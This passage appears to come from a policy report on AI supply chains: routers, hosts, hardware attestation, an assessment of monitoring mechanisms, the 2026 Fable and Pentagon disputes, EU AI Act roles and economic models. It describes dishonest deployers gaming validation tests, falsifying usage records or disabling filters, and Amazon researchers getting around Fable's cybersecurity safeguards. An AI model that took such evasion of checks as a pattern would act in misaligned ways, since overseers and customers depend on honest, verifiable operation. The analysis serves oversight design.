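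OpenRouter has adopted Dragos's method permanently and will require an endpoint to pass validation before it regains zero-retention status. Previously, the status depended on OpenRouter's understanding of each host's policy. Regular tests should catch careless forwarding more reliably, although a dishonest host might learn to recognise the test prompts and treat them properly. OpenRouter can make that harder by making the prompts resemble its customers' requests and varying the secrets in them.

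### Evidence that a setting was applied

Customers would need to do less of this testing if each answer came with proof of how the companies had handled the request. The simplest form is a signed record, in which the platform states which model, filter threshold and storage rule it used and adds a digital signature that nobody else can produce. The signature would show that the platform made the statement and that no router had altered it. The statement could still be false, but the platform would find it hard to deny having made it.

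*Hardware attestation* offers evidence about what a machine is running. The model runs inside a protected area of a chip, known as a trusted execution environment, and the check has four main steps:

1. When the software starts, the hardware calculates a code from it that would change if anyone altered the software.
2. The chip signs a report containing this code, using a key that the operator can't extract.
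3. The customer compares the code with the one published for the approved software.
4. If they match, the customer encrypts the prompt so that only software in that protected area can read it.

The approved software has to include the safety setting as well as the model, because attestation of the model does not verify a content filter that runs on another machine. The place where encryption ends matters just as much. Moore's evidence of copying at the entrance to a host's systems suggests that a protected model would not have helped if another machine had decrypted the prompts first.

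If a request is encrypted all the way to the model, a router can't read the text to translate it, remove a patient's name or check for attacks. The clinic would have to do that work itself or extend the protected area to the router's software.

Ansari reviewed the available technology using companies' documentation from May 2026. The table compares four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it leaves open | Availability |
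|---|---|---|---|
| Signed reasoning and tool calls | Nobody altered them before they returned to the model | Which filter and storage rule applied | Anthropic and Google offer it |
| Hardware attestation | Which software was running | What happened to the prompt outside the protected area | On rented machines, but not through the four companies' model interfaces |
| Signed certificate for each answer | Which prompt, model and protected machine produced it | Whether anyone kept a copy elsewhere | Research only |
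| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated calculation produced the answer, without revealing the model or the prompt | Anything outside the calculation | Research only; far too slow for the largest models |

Anthropic's signatures on Claude's reasoning work across its own service, Bedrock and Google's platform. If a router changed the reasoning before sending it back in the next request, Anthropic's check should detect the change. Google enforces its equivalent more strictly, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing. But the clinic can't use either signature as independent proof, because the provider runs the check.

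Hardware attestation could arrive much sooner than the last two. Google and Amazon already sell protected computing, and Nvidia supports it on its H100 and B200 chips. Ansari expects that companies could extend it to model interfaces within two or three years. Because the technology already exists, Ansari attributes the delay to product decisions.

### How Ansari's mechanisms hold up

These four are among 20 mechanisms that Ansari assessed for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI models. He found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, including usage records, content filters, rate limits and the power to suspend a customer. Two were two or three years away, two needed longer research, and one, the measurement of energy use per request, was speculative.

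Ansari calls something "deployable" if at least one large provider has the underlying technology in production, even if outsiders can't verify the result. For example, he counts reporting of safety tests as deployable because companies can publish such reports, but no provider in his review signs the results in a way that would let others check them.

The ratings involve some judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, matching the original ratings on five and differing by one step on the other two. Ansari also left out Microsoft, reasoning that its service is essentially OpenAI's with business controls added. This omission matters because Foundry's filters and monitoring differ from OpenAI's own.

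Ansari then asked how each mechanism would perform against opponents with different roles and resources. He uses "deployer" for whoever operates the service that runs the model, including the hosts and cloud platforms described here. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms were adequate against users with few resources. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, though three (hardware attestation, signed reasoning and rate limits) offered partial protection.

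This is because most of the mechanisms rely on the deployer to operate them honestly. A host that wants to deceive its customers can report false usage figures, switch off its filter or name the wrong model. Ansari rated the mechanisms against deployers with three levels of resources, and only 11 of the 60 ratings were adequate. Nine of those were against the weakest deployers. The other two were against deployers of medium strength, for attestation and signatures, which rely more on cryptography than on the deployer's honesty.

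The Dragos experiment showed that a host can fail its customers without having a state's resources. Novita said it had forwarded prompts by mistake, and the hosts that attackers had broken into didn't know until Dragos told them. An honest host can produce a false record if its software is misconfigured, so customers need some evidence that doesn't come from the host alone.

Ansari also describes problems that arise when developers and platforms build the same safeguard differently. For example, a deployer may want to scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Anthropic can return the reasoning in full or as a summary, and OpenAI returns only a summary. Google shows the reasoning in its web console but sends programmers a signed code that they can't read. If the clinic built a monitor around Claude's reasoning and then changed models, the monitor might have much less to examine,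 or nothing. A law that required only "monitoring of reasoning" would mean something different for each company.

Platforms also add their own controls that the customer can neither adjust nor appeal. For an open-weight model run on a private machine without an intermediary, Ansari suggests controls on the chips.

A separate filter still works after someone retrains a model to stop refusing, but it helps most when different companies control the model and the filter. Hosts of open-weight models often control both, so customers who want a filter their host can't switch off have to run it on their own machines.

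## Bargaining between developers, platforms and large customers

Customers who can't run their own filter have to persuade a supplier to change its settings. Their chances depend largely on what the supplier would lose by refusing. Three disputes in 2026 made this kind of bargaining public. All three involved Anthropic, whose lawsuits and public statements put more of its dealings on record than is usual. Less public negotiations involving other companies may therefore have gone differently.

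### What gives each side leverage

A developer has the most bargaining power when its model has no close substitute. The Pentagon banned Claude as a security risk in February 2026 but ordered Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Five days after the announcement, the Pentagon's chief negotiator told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). But this advantage has limits. Officials had already told Anthropic that they had many other vendors, and OpenAI took over the work within hours of the ban.

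A cloud platform controls a developer's distribution and often its computing. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud platforms, so a long dispute with one of them would be expensive. But a platform without a popular new model may lose customers to a competitor that has it. AWS announced Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock within minutes of the model's release, and the security research firm Securosis accused AWS of rushing to avoid looking left behind.

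Large customers have leverage partly because granting an exception costs a developer about the same for any customer. Suppose Anthropic has to spend $20,000 on lawyers' and engineers' time to agree special storage terms. That is 0.4% of a year's revenue from a bank that spends $5 million a year, but more than three years' revenue from the clinic, which spends $6,000 a year. A thousand such clinics would together spend more than the bank, but they would have to bargain as a group.

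Investors have less direct power over a developer than one might expect from the amount they invest. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, for example, carries little voting power. An investor that damages the developer also reduces the value of its own stake.

A government can be both a customer and a regulator. Unlike a bank, it can threaten to ban a product, and companies that its officials consult may influence how it uses that power.

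### Anthropic's storage condition for Fable

Until June 2026, AWS could promise Bedrock customers that their prompts stayed inside Amazon's systems and that model developers never saw them. Many regulated companies had chosen Bedrock for that reason. To use Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5, which arrived on June 9, customers had to choose a setting that shared prompts and answers with Anthropic for 30-day storage and human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. AWS warned in its launch announcement that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

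Anthropic imposed the requirement on every platform, but AWS decided how to introduce it on Bedrock. Securosis complained that AWS gave security teams no notice. At launch, AWS published instructions for turning on sharing but none for blocking it across an organisation. Anyone with a suitable access key could change the setting for a whole account with one command. A hospital programmer who wanted to try the new model could have turned on sharing before the hospital's lawyers knew the setting existed.

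Customers objected quickly. InfoQ quotes a German user who called the condition a "deal breaker" and expected many European companies to agree. Another user had health data, which American law bars a supplier from handling without a specific kind of contract. The user had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. The clinic would have had the same problem.

Chris Farris, the Securosis researcher who wrote its critique, argued that Bedrock's value lay in separating customers from developers. Without that, he wrote, it was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". He also feared that American authorities could demand the stored text from Anthropic, though that risk was not entirely new, since Amazon is also an American company.

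It was unclear even where the text would be stored. Farris noticed that AWS described the data as leaving its systems, while Anthropic's support page said data from Bedrock stayed in AWS's systems. He suggested both could be right if Anthropic's reviewers read the text in Amazon's storage.

By autumn, AWS did the reviewing itself and no longer shared prompts with Anthropic. In early September, Anthropic also announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer-held storage system described earlier.

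Anthropic said it had developed the safeguards with more than 100 customers and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It also worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Eight of the centre's members helped define who would hold the data and the encryption keys, and when a person could read the text. The banks had in effect bargained as a group, which small customers such as clinics would find very hard to organise.

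### Who gave way over storage

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the September announcement as a retreat under pressure from business customers. Anthropic's own statements partly support this account. The company acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data storage, and it designed the new system around their objections. It had already admitted in its June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the requirement "carries real costs for us with customers".

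The claim that Anthropic changed course because it feared losing these customers is an inference. Neither Anthropic nor the customers it named disclosed any threat to leave, and the amount of business at stake is unknown. Anthropic may have been responding to OpenAI, which had announced a similar system in August. The two explanations could both be true, since a bank's threat to leave is more credible when another developer offers what it wants.

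Amazon's role is harder to establish. It may have insisted on keeping the text in its own systems, or Anthropic may have been glad to hand over an expensive job. Or perhaps the data would never have moved, and AWS was correcting a misleading description. AWS gives no reason for the change in its documentation.

Anthropic conceded less to ordinary Bedrock customers than Willing's headline suggests. To use Fable, they still have to accept 30 days of storage and possible human review, though AWS, rather than Anthropic, stores the data and conducts any review. That satisfies a hospital that objected to Anthropic's staff reading its prompts, but a hospital that objected to any outsider storing them has to qualify for an exemption.

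The consultation is also little evidence of what smaller customers wanted, because its participants were, according to Help Net Security, a self-selected group of large buyers. A bank with a security department may be glad to investigate its own alerts, but a clinic might prefer that someone else did it.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The storage condition had been in force for three days when Anthropic took both models offline. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the withdrawal to tests by Amazon researchers, who found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy reportedly stressed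 that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback.

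By Anthropic's account, officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. A formal directive at 5:21 p.m. barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had turned off both models for everyone. It also asked AWS to revoke access on Bedrock.

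Anthropic complied but objected publicly. It described the weakness as narrow and said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

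Officials blamed Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and that "Dario refused", according to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026). Anthropic says it received no details of the threat in the Friday call, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account.

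Amazon did not confirm to Reuters that it had discussed Anthropic's models with officials, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks and that Amazon does not share details of those discussions.

Amazon had conflicting interests. It lost a product it had just started selling and put the value of its own investment at risk, but it also develops models that compete with Claude. None of the reporting shows that Jassy wanted the government to remove Fable, and Herrera and Nolan could not tell whether he expected it to. They cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Amazon's warning probably triggered the decision without being its only cause.

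The government lifted the controls on June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

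Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing for tests. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for judging how serious a weakness is. The proposed scale is based on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the weakness helps with, how much work an attack would take, and how easily others could discover the technique. With such a scale, Amazon and Anthropic might still have disagreed about Fable, but officials would have had common criteria for assessing the companies' conflicting impressions.

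Customers who bought directly from Anthropic regained access to Fable on July 1. Anthropic promised to restore it on cloud platforms "as quickly as possible", so a hospital using Bedrock had to wait a little longer. Amazon had no right to set Anthropic's classifier, and no report suggests that it asked for a stricter one. Amazon's warning nevertheless led to tighter safeguards for Fable's users, including those on competing platforms.

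### How Claude reached the Pentagon

The Pentagon dispute concerned a usage policy, which Anthropic had less power to enforce than it would a classifier. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, through Anthropic's "partner platforms" since March 2025. One partner was reportedly Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military.

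These partners had accepted a usage policy looser than the one for Anthropic's commercial customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The system recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. Anthropic says it could influence the model's behaviour only before deployment, mainly through training.

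The partners probably could not waive the limits, because they had made their promise to Anthropic and only Anthropic could release them from it. The department evidently thought so too, since it negotiated with Anthropic when it wanted the limits removed. It is less clear whether a partner could have enforced the limits. A company that runs the software may be able to log or block requests, but it would have had to police its own customer's secret work.

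Loosening a refusal was much easier in an earlier incident, when nobody disagreed about the purpose. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A private clinic with a similar complaint would probably have had to rewrite its prompts or try another model.

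### "All lawful uses"

In September 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", including by contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. On surveillance, it was concerned that existing law did not account for what AI can do with large amounts of information about Americans. It told the department that it did not want to approve individual operations and offered to help it move to another supplier.

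Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called these concerns understandable but would not let a supplier hold a veto over the department. On January 9, 2026, he had ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use, so an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted that order. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and exclude it from the department's work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits, even though the first threat treated Claude as too dangerous to use.

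Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to their work for the department.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". It also announced three limits of its own: no domestic mass surveillance, no autonomous weapons, and no automated high-stakes decisions. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* examines whether these limits are as strong as the ones Anthropic had wanted.

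OpenAI's limit on weapons applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's policy calls for an "appropriate" level of human judgment over the use of force but does not define "appropriate". OpenAI said that it offers its models only through the cloud and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The Decoder replies that a drone could receive targeting decisions from a distant server without a person approving them.

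Amodei objected to the surveillance terms because the government can legally buy commercial data about Americans and analyse it with AI. An agreement that relied on existing law might allow this, while an explicit prohibition could rule it out. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, answered that critics were inconsistent if they distrusted the government's reading of the law but expected it to honour Anthropic's contract. She has a point, because both companies depend on the department to keep its word, but precise wording leaves less room for dispute about what the department promised.

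OpenAI may have kept more technical control than Anthropic had, because it negotiated safeguards and cloud-only use in its deal with the department. It is unclear how much of the department's activity OpenAI can see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer. The two companies might have been in a stronger position together if Anthropic had accepted those terms, but it had already rejected their central phrase.

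### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticism. She held that the department could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties in retaliation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the ruling a major legal victory and said the government would probably appeal.

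The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on September 25. The law behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, while the law in the California case concerns an "adversary". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even if Anthropic means well. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

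The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could control Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The negotiations had broken down over contract terms, but the court relied largely on behaviour trained into the model. A developer can therefore lose the government as a customer over refusals it built into a model, even if it has no access to the model afterwards.

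Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes. National Law Review adds that the court's reasoning could also apply to ordinary software companies, because many can cut off customers who don't pay. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November. Meanwhile, the department can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

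### What changed and who benefited

The table compares the outcomes, including what a deployer as small as the clinic could have obtained.

| Case | What changed | Who changed it | What a small deployer could have obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable on Bedrock | AWS, not Anthropic, reviews stored prompts | AWS and Anthropic; who proposed it is unknown | The same change, without asking |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Eligible customers can hold the stored prompts themselves | Anthropic, with large customers and three clouds | A chance to apply |
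| Fable's return | A stricter cybersecurity classifier | Anthropic, under government pressure after Amazon's report | The stricter classifier, with no say in it |
| The health agency's refusals | Claude became usable for its work | Anthropic, with partners and the government | Probably ordinary customer support |
| The Pentagon | The department replaced a supplier that kept two limits with one that accepted its wording | The department | No comparable exception, but a free choice of other models |

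Small customers sometimes gain from bargaining they had no part in. In June the clinic would have had to let Anthropic store its patients' questions or use an older model. By autumn it could use Fable under its existing relationship with AWS, though it still had to let the questions be stored. The clinic may not get the next concession, because the request form for Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that completing the form does not guarantee access.

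Disputes between other parties can also harm small customers. Suppose the clinic treats soldiers under a defence contract that forbids it to use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of the contract". According to National Law Review, it is uncertain whether such a clause covers office software that only indirectly supports the work. The clinic might give up Claude altogether to avoid the risk of breaching the contract.

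### Do platforms weaken a developer's control?

Anthropic appears to have kept its control while selling through platforms. Amazon was one of its largest investors, supplied much of its computing and sold its models, yet it launched Fable on Anthropic's terms and could not keep its old privacy promise. Microsoft was also an investor and a seller, but it restricted its employees' use of Fable because of the storage rule, which suggests that it had no exemption at the time. Anthropic also got both models removed from Bedrock within hours of the June directive. OpenAI's approval rule for routers likewise depends on a developer's power to refuse access.

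These conditions are fairly easy to enforce because a platform can apply them before the model answers. Bedrock rejects a Fable request if the account does not allow storage, and nobody has to judge what the customer is doing. The Pentagon limits were harder to enforce because they depended on the purpose of each request. An instruction to match names across two large databases could be part of a search for foreign spies or part of mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic could see neither the instruction nor the databases.

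The partner platforms are only partly responsible for this, because secrecy weakens enforcement with or without an intermediary. A department doing classified work would probably have kept Anthropic from seeing its prompts even if it had bought Claude directly, as would a bank that buys from a developer with zero data retention. An intermediary can, however, add another company whose cooperation the developer needs.

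Platforms gained influence in less formal ways. AWS now reads flagged Fable prompts that Anthropic had wanted to review, so Anthropic depends on Amazon's staff to recognise misuse. Amazon also had access to senior officials and could warn them about a competitor's product that Amazon itself sold. Both affected how Anthropic's rules worked in practice, though neither let Amazon rewrite them.

A developer's power to set conditions also depends on how much customers want its model. Banks wanted Fable enough to help Anthropic design a storage system they could accept. The Pentagon wanted Claude too, but it had an alternative and would not accept the two limits. Anthropic can still refuse to sell Claude without those limits, but the limits will not restrict what the department does with OpenAI's models.

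## Legal duties and incentives along the chain

A law can bind every supplier at once, so customers cannot escape it by switching models. The European Union's AI Act does this for general-purpose models, which other companies build into many products. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the office can request documents, test models, demand corrections and issue fines. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict access to a model, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

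Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) that the duties had already applied for a year, but the Commission could not investigate or punish a breach until August. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice that they can use to show compliance, but Meta has not.

### Roles under the AI Act

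In the Act, the "provider" of a model is normally the company that developed it. A "downstream provider" is an organisation that builds a model into its own system, and a "deployer" is any organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The clinic is probably both a downstream provider and a deployer, because it built its chatbot and also uses it.

| Role in the Act | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
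| Provider of a general-purpose model | The developer | Document the model, inform authorities and downstream providers, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. For the most advanced models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks |
| Downstream provider | The clinic, as builder of the chatbot | Make sure patients know they are dealing with a machine. Much more if the system is high-risk |
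| Distributor | A company that resells another firm's finished AI system | For high-risk systems, check the required marking and papers, and hold back a system that seems to break the rules |
| Deployer | The clinic, as user of the chatbot | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

Most of the duties in the last two rows do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, became law in July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2, 2028. The law firm Heuking (2026) notes that the provisions on general-purpose models did not change, so the developer's duties are already in force, while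 a hospital has at least another year to prepare for its own.

The clinic's chatbot might be high-risk if it counts as a medical device or sorts emergency patients by urgency, but it may well not be if it only explains leaflets.

### What a developer has to pass down

Under the Act, a developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. This includes the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, the size and format of inputs it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers of freely licensed open-weight models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with weapons or loss of human control.

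The documents the Act requires describe only the model. The clinic could receive all of them for Claude and still not know how strict its cloud platform's filter is or how long the platform keeps prompts.

DataRobot (2026) is an intermediary that sells software for building and running AI applications. Its 42-page policy of September 15, 2026, lists the upstream documents for each model it offers. Most entries have links for technical documentation, copyright policy, training data and safety.

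The list also shows how the wrong information can reach customers. DataRobot links to Anthropic's own model reports for Claude bought directly from Anthropic, but its training data entry for Claude on Bedrock links to Amazon's report on Nova, a different model that Amazon developed. One of the safety links for Claude on Bedrock opens a Google search for a paper about Nova, so a hospital that relied on the Bedrock entry would be reading about the wrong model.

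DataRobot lists the training summary as "n/a" for several Cohere and Mistral models. This may be lawful, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

Companies that build on general-purpose models can now report suspected violations by the models' developers to the European Commission, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The clinic could use this channel if a developer withheld documents it needed. The channel would be of little use against a platform that changed a filter without notice, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the models' providers.

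### When changing a model makes a company its provider

A host that retrains an open-weight model can take on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by PYMNTS, the test is whether the retraining leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". A rough measure is whether it used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the host cannot know or estimate the original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (single arithmetic steps) for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

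Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ operations, and a host removes its refusals with further training that takes 10²¹. The host has used 0.01% of the original compute, about 1/3,300 of the threshold, but has changed the model's safety more than many larger projects would, such as teaching it a new language.

The host's position is not entirely secure, because the computing measure only indicates a significant change and does not define one. The Commission could argue that removing refusals from a dangerous model increases its systemic risk. The host could reply that the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and specifies the one-third measure. Even if the host did count as a provider, its duties would cover only its own modification.

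Most safety settings that intermediaries control involve no training. A platform can switch off a filter, add a system prompt or change how long it stores prompts without coming closer to the threshold.

### Where a router fits

A router that only forwards requests does not fit any of the Act's roles well. It has not developed or retrained a model. The law firm Freshfields notes that a developer remains the provider even if another party's repository holds the model, and the same reasoning should apply to a router. The router is probably not a distributor either, because the Act defines distributors as companies that supply AI systems, and a model becomes a system only when someone adds parts such as a user interface.

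This would change if the router ran its own chat website, because it would then be offering a system and would have to tell visitors that they were talking to a machine. It could also become a model's provider if it had the model made and sold it under its own name.

The Act's rules on high-risk systems may also cover routers. The maker of such a system and any company that supplies it with components or services must agree in writing on the information and technical help the maker needs. DataRobot already describes itself as a component supplier under this article. If the clinic's chatbot were high-risk, the clinic could have grounds to demand a similar agreement from its router, including notice of which hosts the router uses. This is an inference from the Act's wording, and the rule does not apply until the high-risk provisions do.

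Routers can also expose their customers to duties they did not expect. Some developers exclude European use of their models. If a company builds such a model into a system for the European market anyway, it becomes the model's provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A European clinic that chose an unfamiliar model through a router could therefore owe the Commission documentation about the model's training, which the clinic knows nothing about. If the developer stayed anonymous, as Ox Alpha's did, the clinic could not check whether the developer had excluded Europe.

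The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online intermediaries, fits even less well. It recognises three kinds of service: mere conduits, which transmit other people's information; caching services, which store it temporarily to speed up transmission; and hosting services, which store it at a user's request. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service that combines features of a search engine and an online platform. The argument relies partly on ChatGPT's storage of users' prompts and the custom versions of ChatGPT they create.

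A router resembles a conduit but may not qualify for a conduit's protection from liability for what it transmits. That protection applies only if the conduit does not select the receiver or alter the information, and OpenRouter by default chooses the host and translates the request. The model's answer also does not come from a user. A router's stored presets look more like hosting, as do the model files on a site such as Hugging Face.

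The classification has limited bearing on safety settings, because the Digital Services Act deals mainly with illegal content and does not specify which filter a router must run. The Act's strictest duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU, while OpenRouter reported just over 10 million developers and companies worldwide in August.

### Government approval of customers in the United States

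The US federal government has acted on particular models instead of assigning roles. A June 2026 executive order introduced pre-release reviews of new models, which Semafor describes as "nominally voluntary". *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, explains that the order seeks government access up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement.

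The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed that a voluntary review can put a lot of pressure on a developer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that the government asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this preview. The plan came out of talks with two White House offices, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then warned OpenAI not to proceed without approval from more agencies. Altman wrote that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

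None of the reporting describes a separate duty for cloud platforms or routers. OpenAI had to hold back access, and a platform could sell only what OpenAI released to it. The export-control directive that took Fable offline that month likewise went to the developer, which asked AWS to cut off its customers.

Approval by customer would be awkward for a router. Approving the router as a single customer would admit thousands of companies that officials had not examined. For officials to approve each company, the router would have to identify its customers to OpenAI, and it normally shares a coded identity at most. The problem did not last long for GPT-5.6, since one version, Luna, was the second most-used model on OpenRouter by early September, but it could return with the next restricted model. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of its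 framework, so platforms have no public text to help them prepare.

State law also focuses on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. DataRobot lists Anthropic's SB 53 framework among its documents for European purposes, so the California requirement already helps customers elsewhere.

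Courts may extend responsibility further along the chain. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose teenage son had died by suicide pursue claims against Google as well as the chatbot's maker, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether Google was responsible. The theory should pose a greater legal risk to a cloud platform that helps a customer build its product than to a router that only forwards requests.

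### A model of competition and subsidies

A legal duty on one company also changes what is profitable for other companies. Three recent economic models examine this. In the first, from *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) study one developer and two competing firms that adapt its model and sell products to consumers. They examine which policies increase consumer surplus, the value consumers get beyond what they pay, but do not model safety separately.

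The companies act in this order:

1. The developer sets one price for *fine-tuning* (further training on a firm's own data) and another for each request.
2. Each firm decides how much data, *V*, to use. The quality of its product is *q* = α + *V*, where α is the quality of the original model.
3. The firms see each other's quality and set their prices.
4. Consumers buy.

Demand for firm *i*, whose competitor is *j*, is

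*dᵢ* = 1 − *pᵢ* − θₚ(*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*) + *qᵢ* + θ_q(*qᵢ* − *qⱼ*)

*p* is price, θₚ measures how readily customers leave for a cheaper product, and θ_q measures how readily they leave for a better one. Fine-tuning costs the developer *c_F V*² for computing and the firm *c_V V*² to prepare data, so each extra unit of quality costs more than the last.

Stronger price competition lowers prices, but it also lowers the reward for quality, so firms may fine-tune less. Consumers gain overall only if *c_F* + 2*c_V* is above a certain level. Suppose, for example, that a product has quality *q* = 0.50 and price *p* = 0.80. Consumer surplus from each firm is ½(1 + *q* − *p*)², or 0.245. If a price war cuts the price to 0.70 but quality falls to 0.35, the surplus drops to about 0.211.

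Computing subsidies, by contrast, repay their cost only when the two costs are low. A later passage of policy advice in the paper reverses these conditions, but the abstract agrees with the formal results. Stronger competition on quality always benefits consumers and the developer but reduces the firms' profits. Price competition and subsidies can leave everyone better off, because the developer may respond by lowering its fees.

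If safety counts as part of quality, the results support rules that make safety easier to compare. Customers struggle to compare filters when "high" is the strictest setting on Bedrock and the loosest on Foundry. A duty to publish error rates for a common set of prompts would encourage the kind of competition that helps consumers in every version of the model.

### A model of spending on safety

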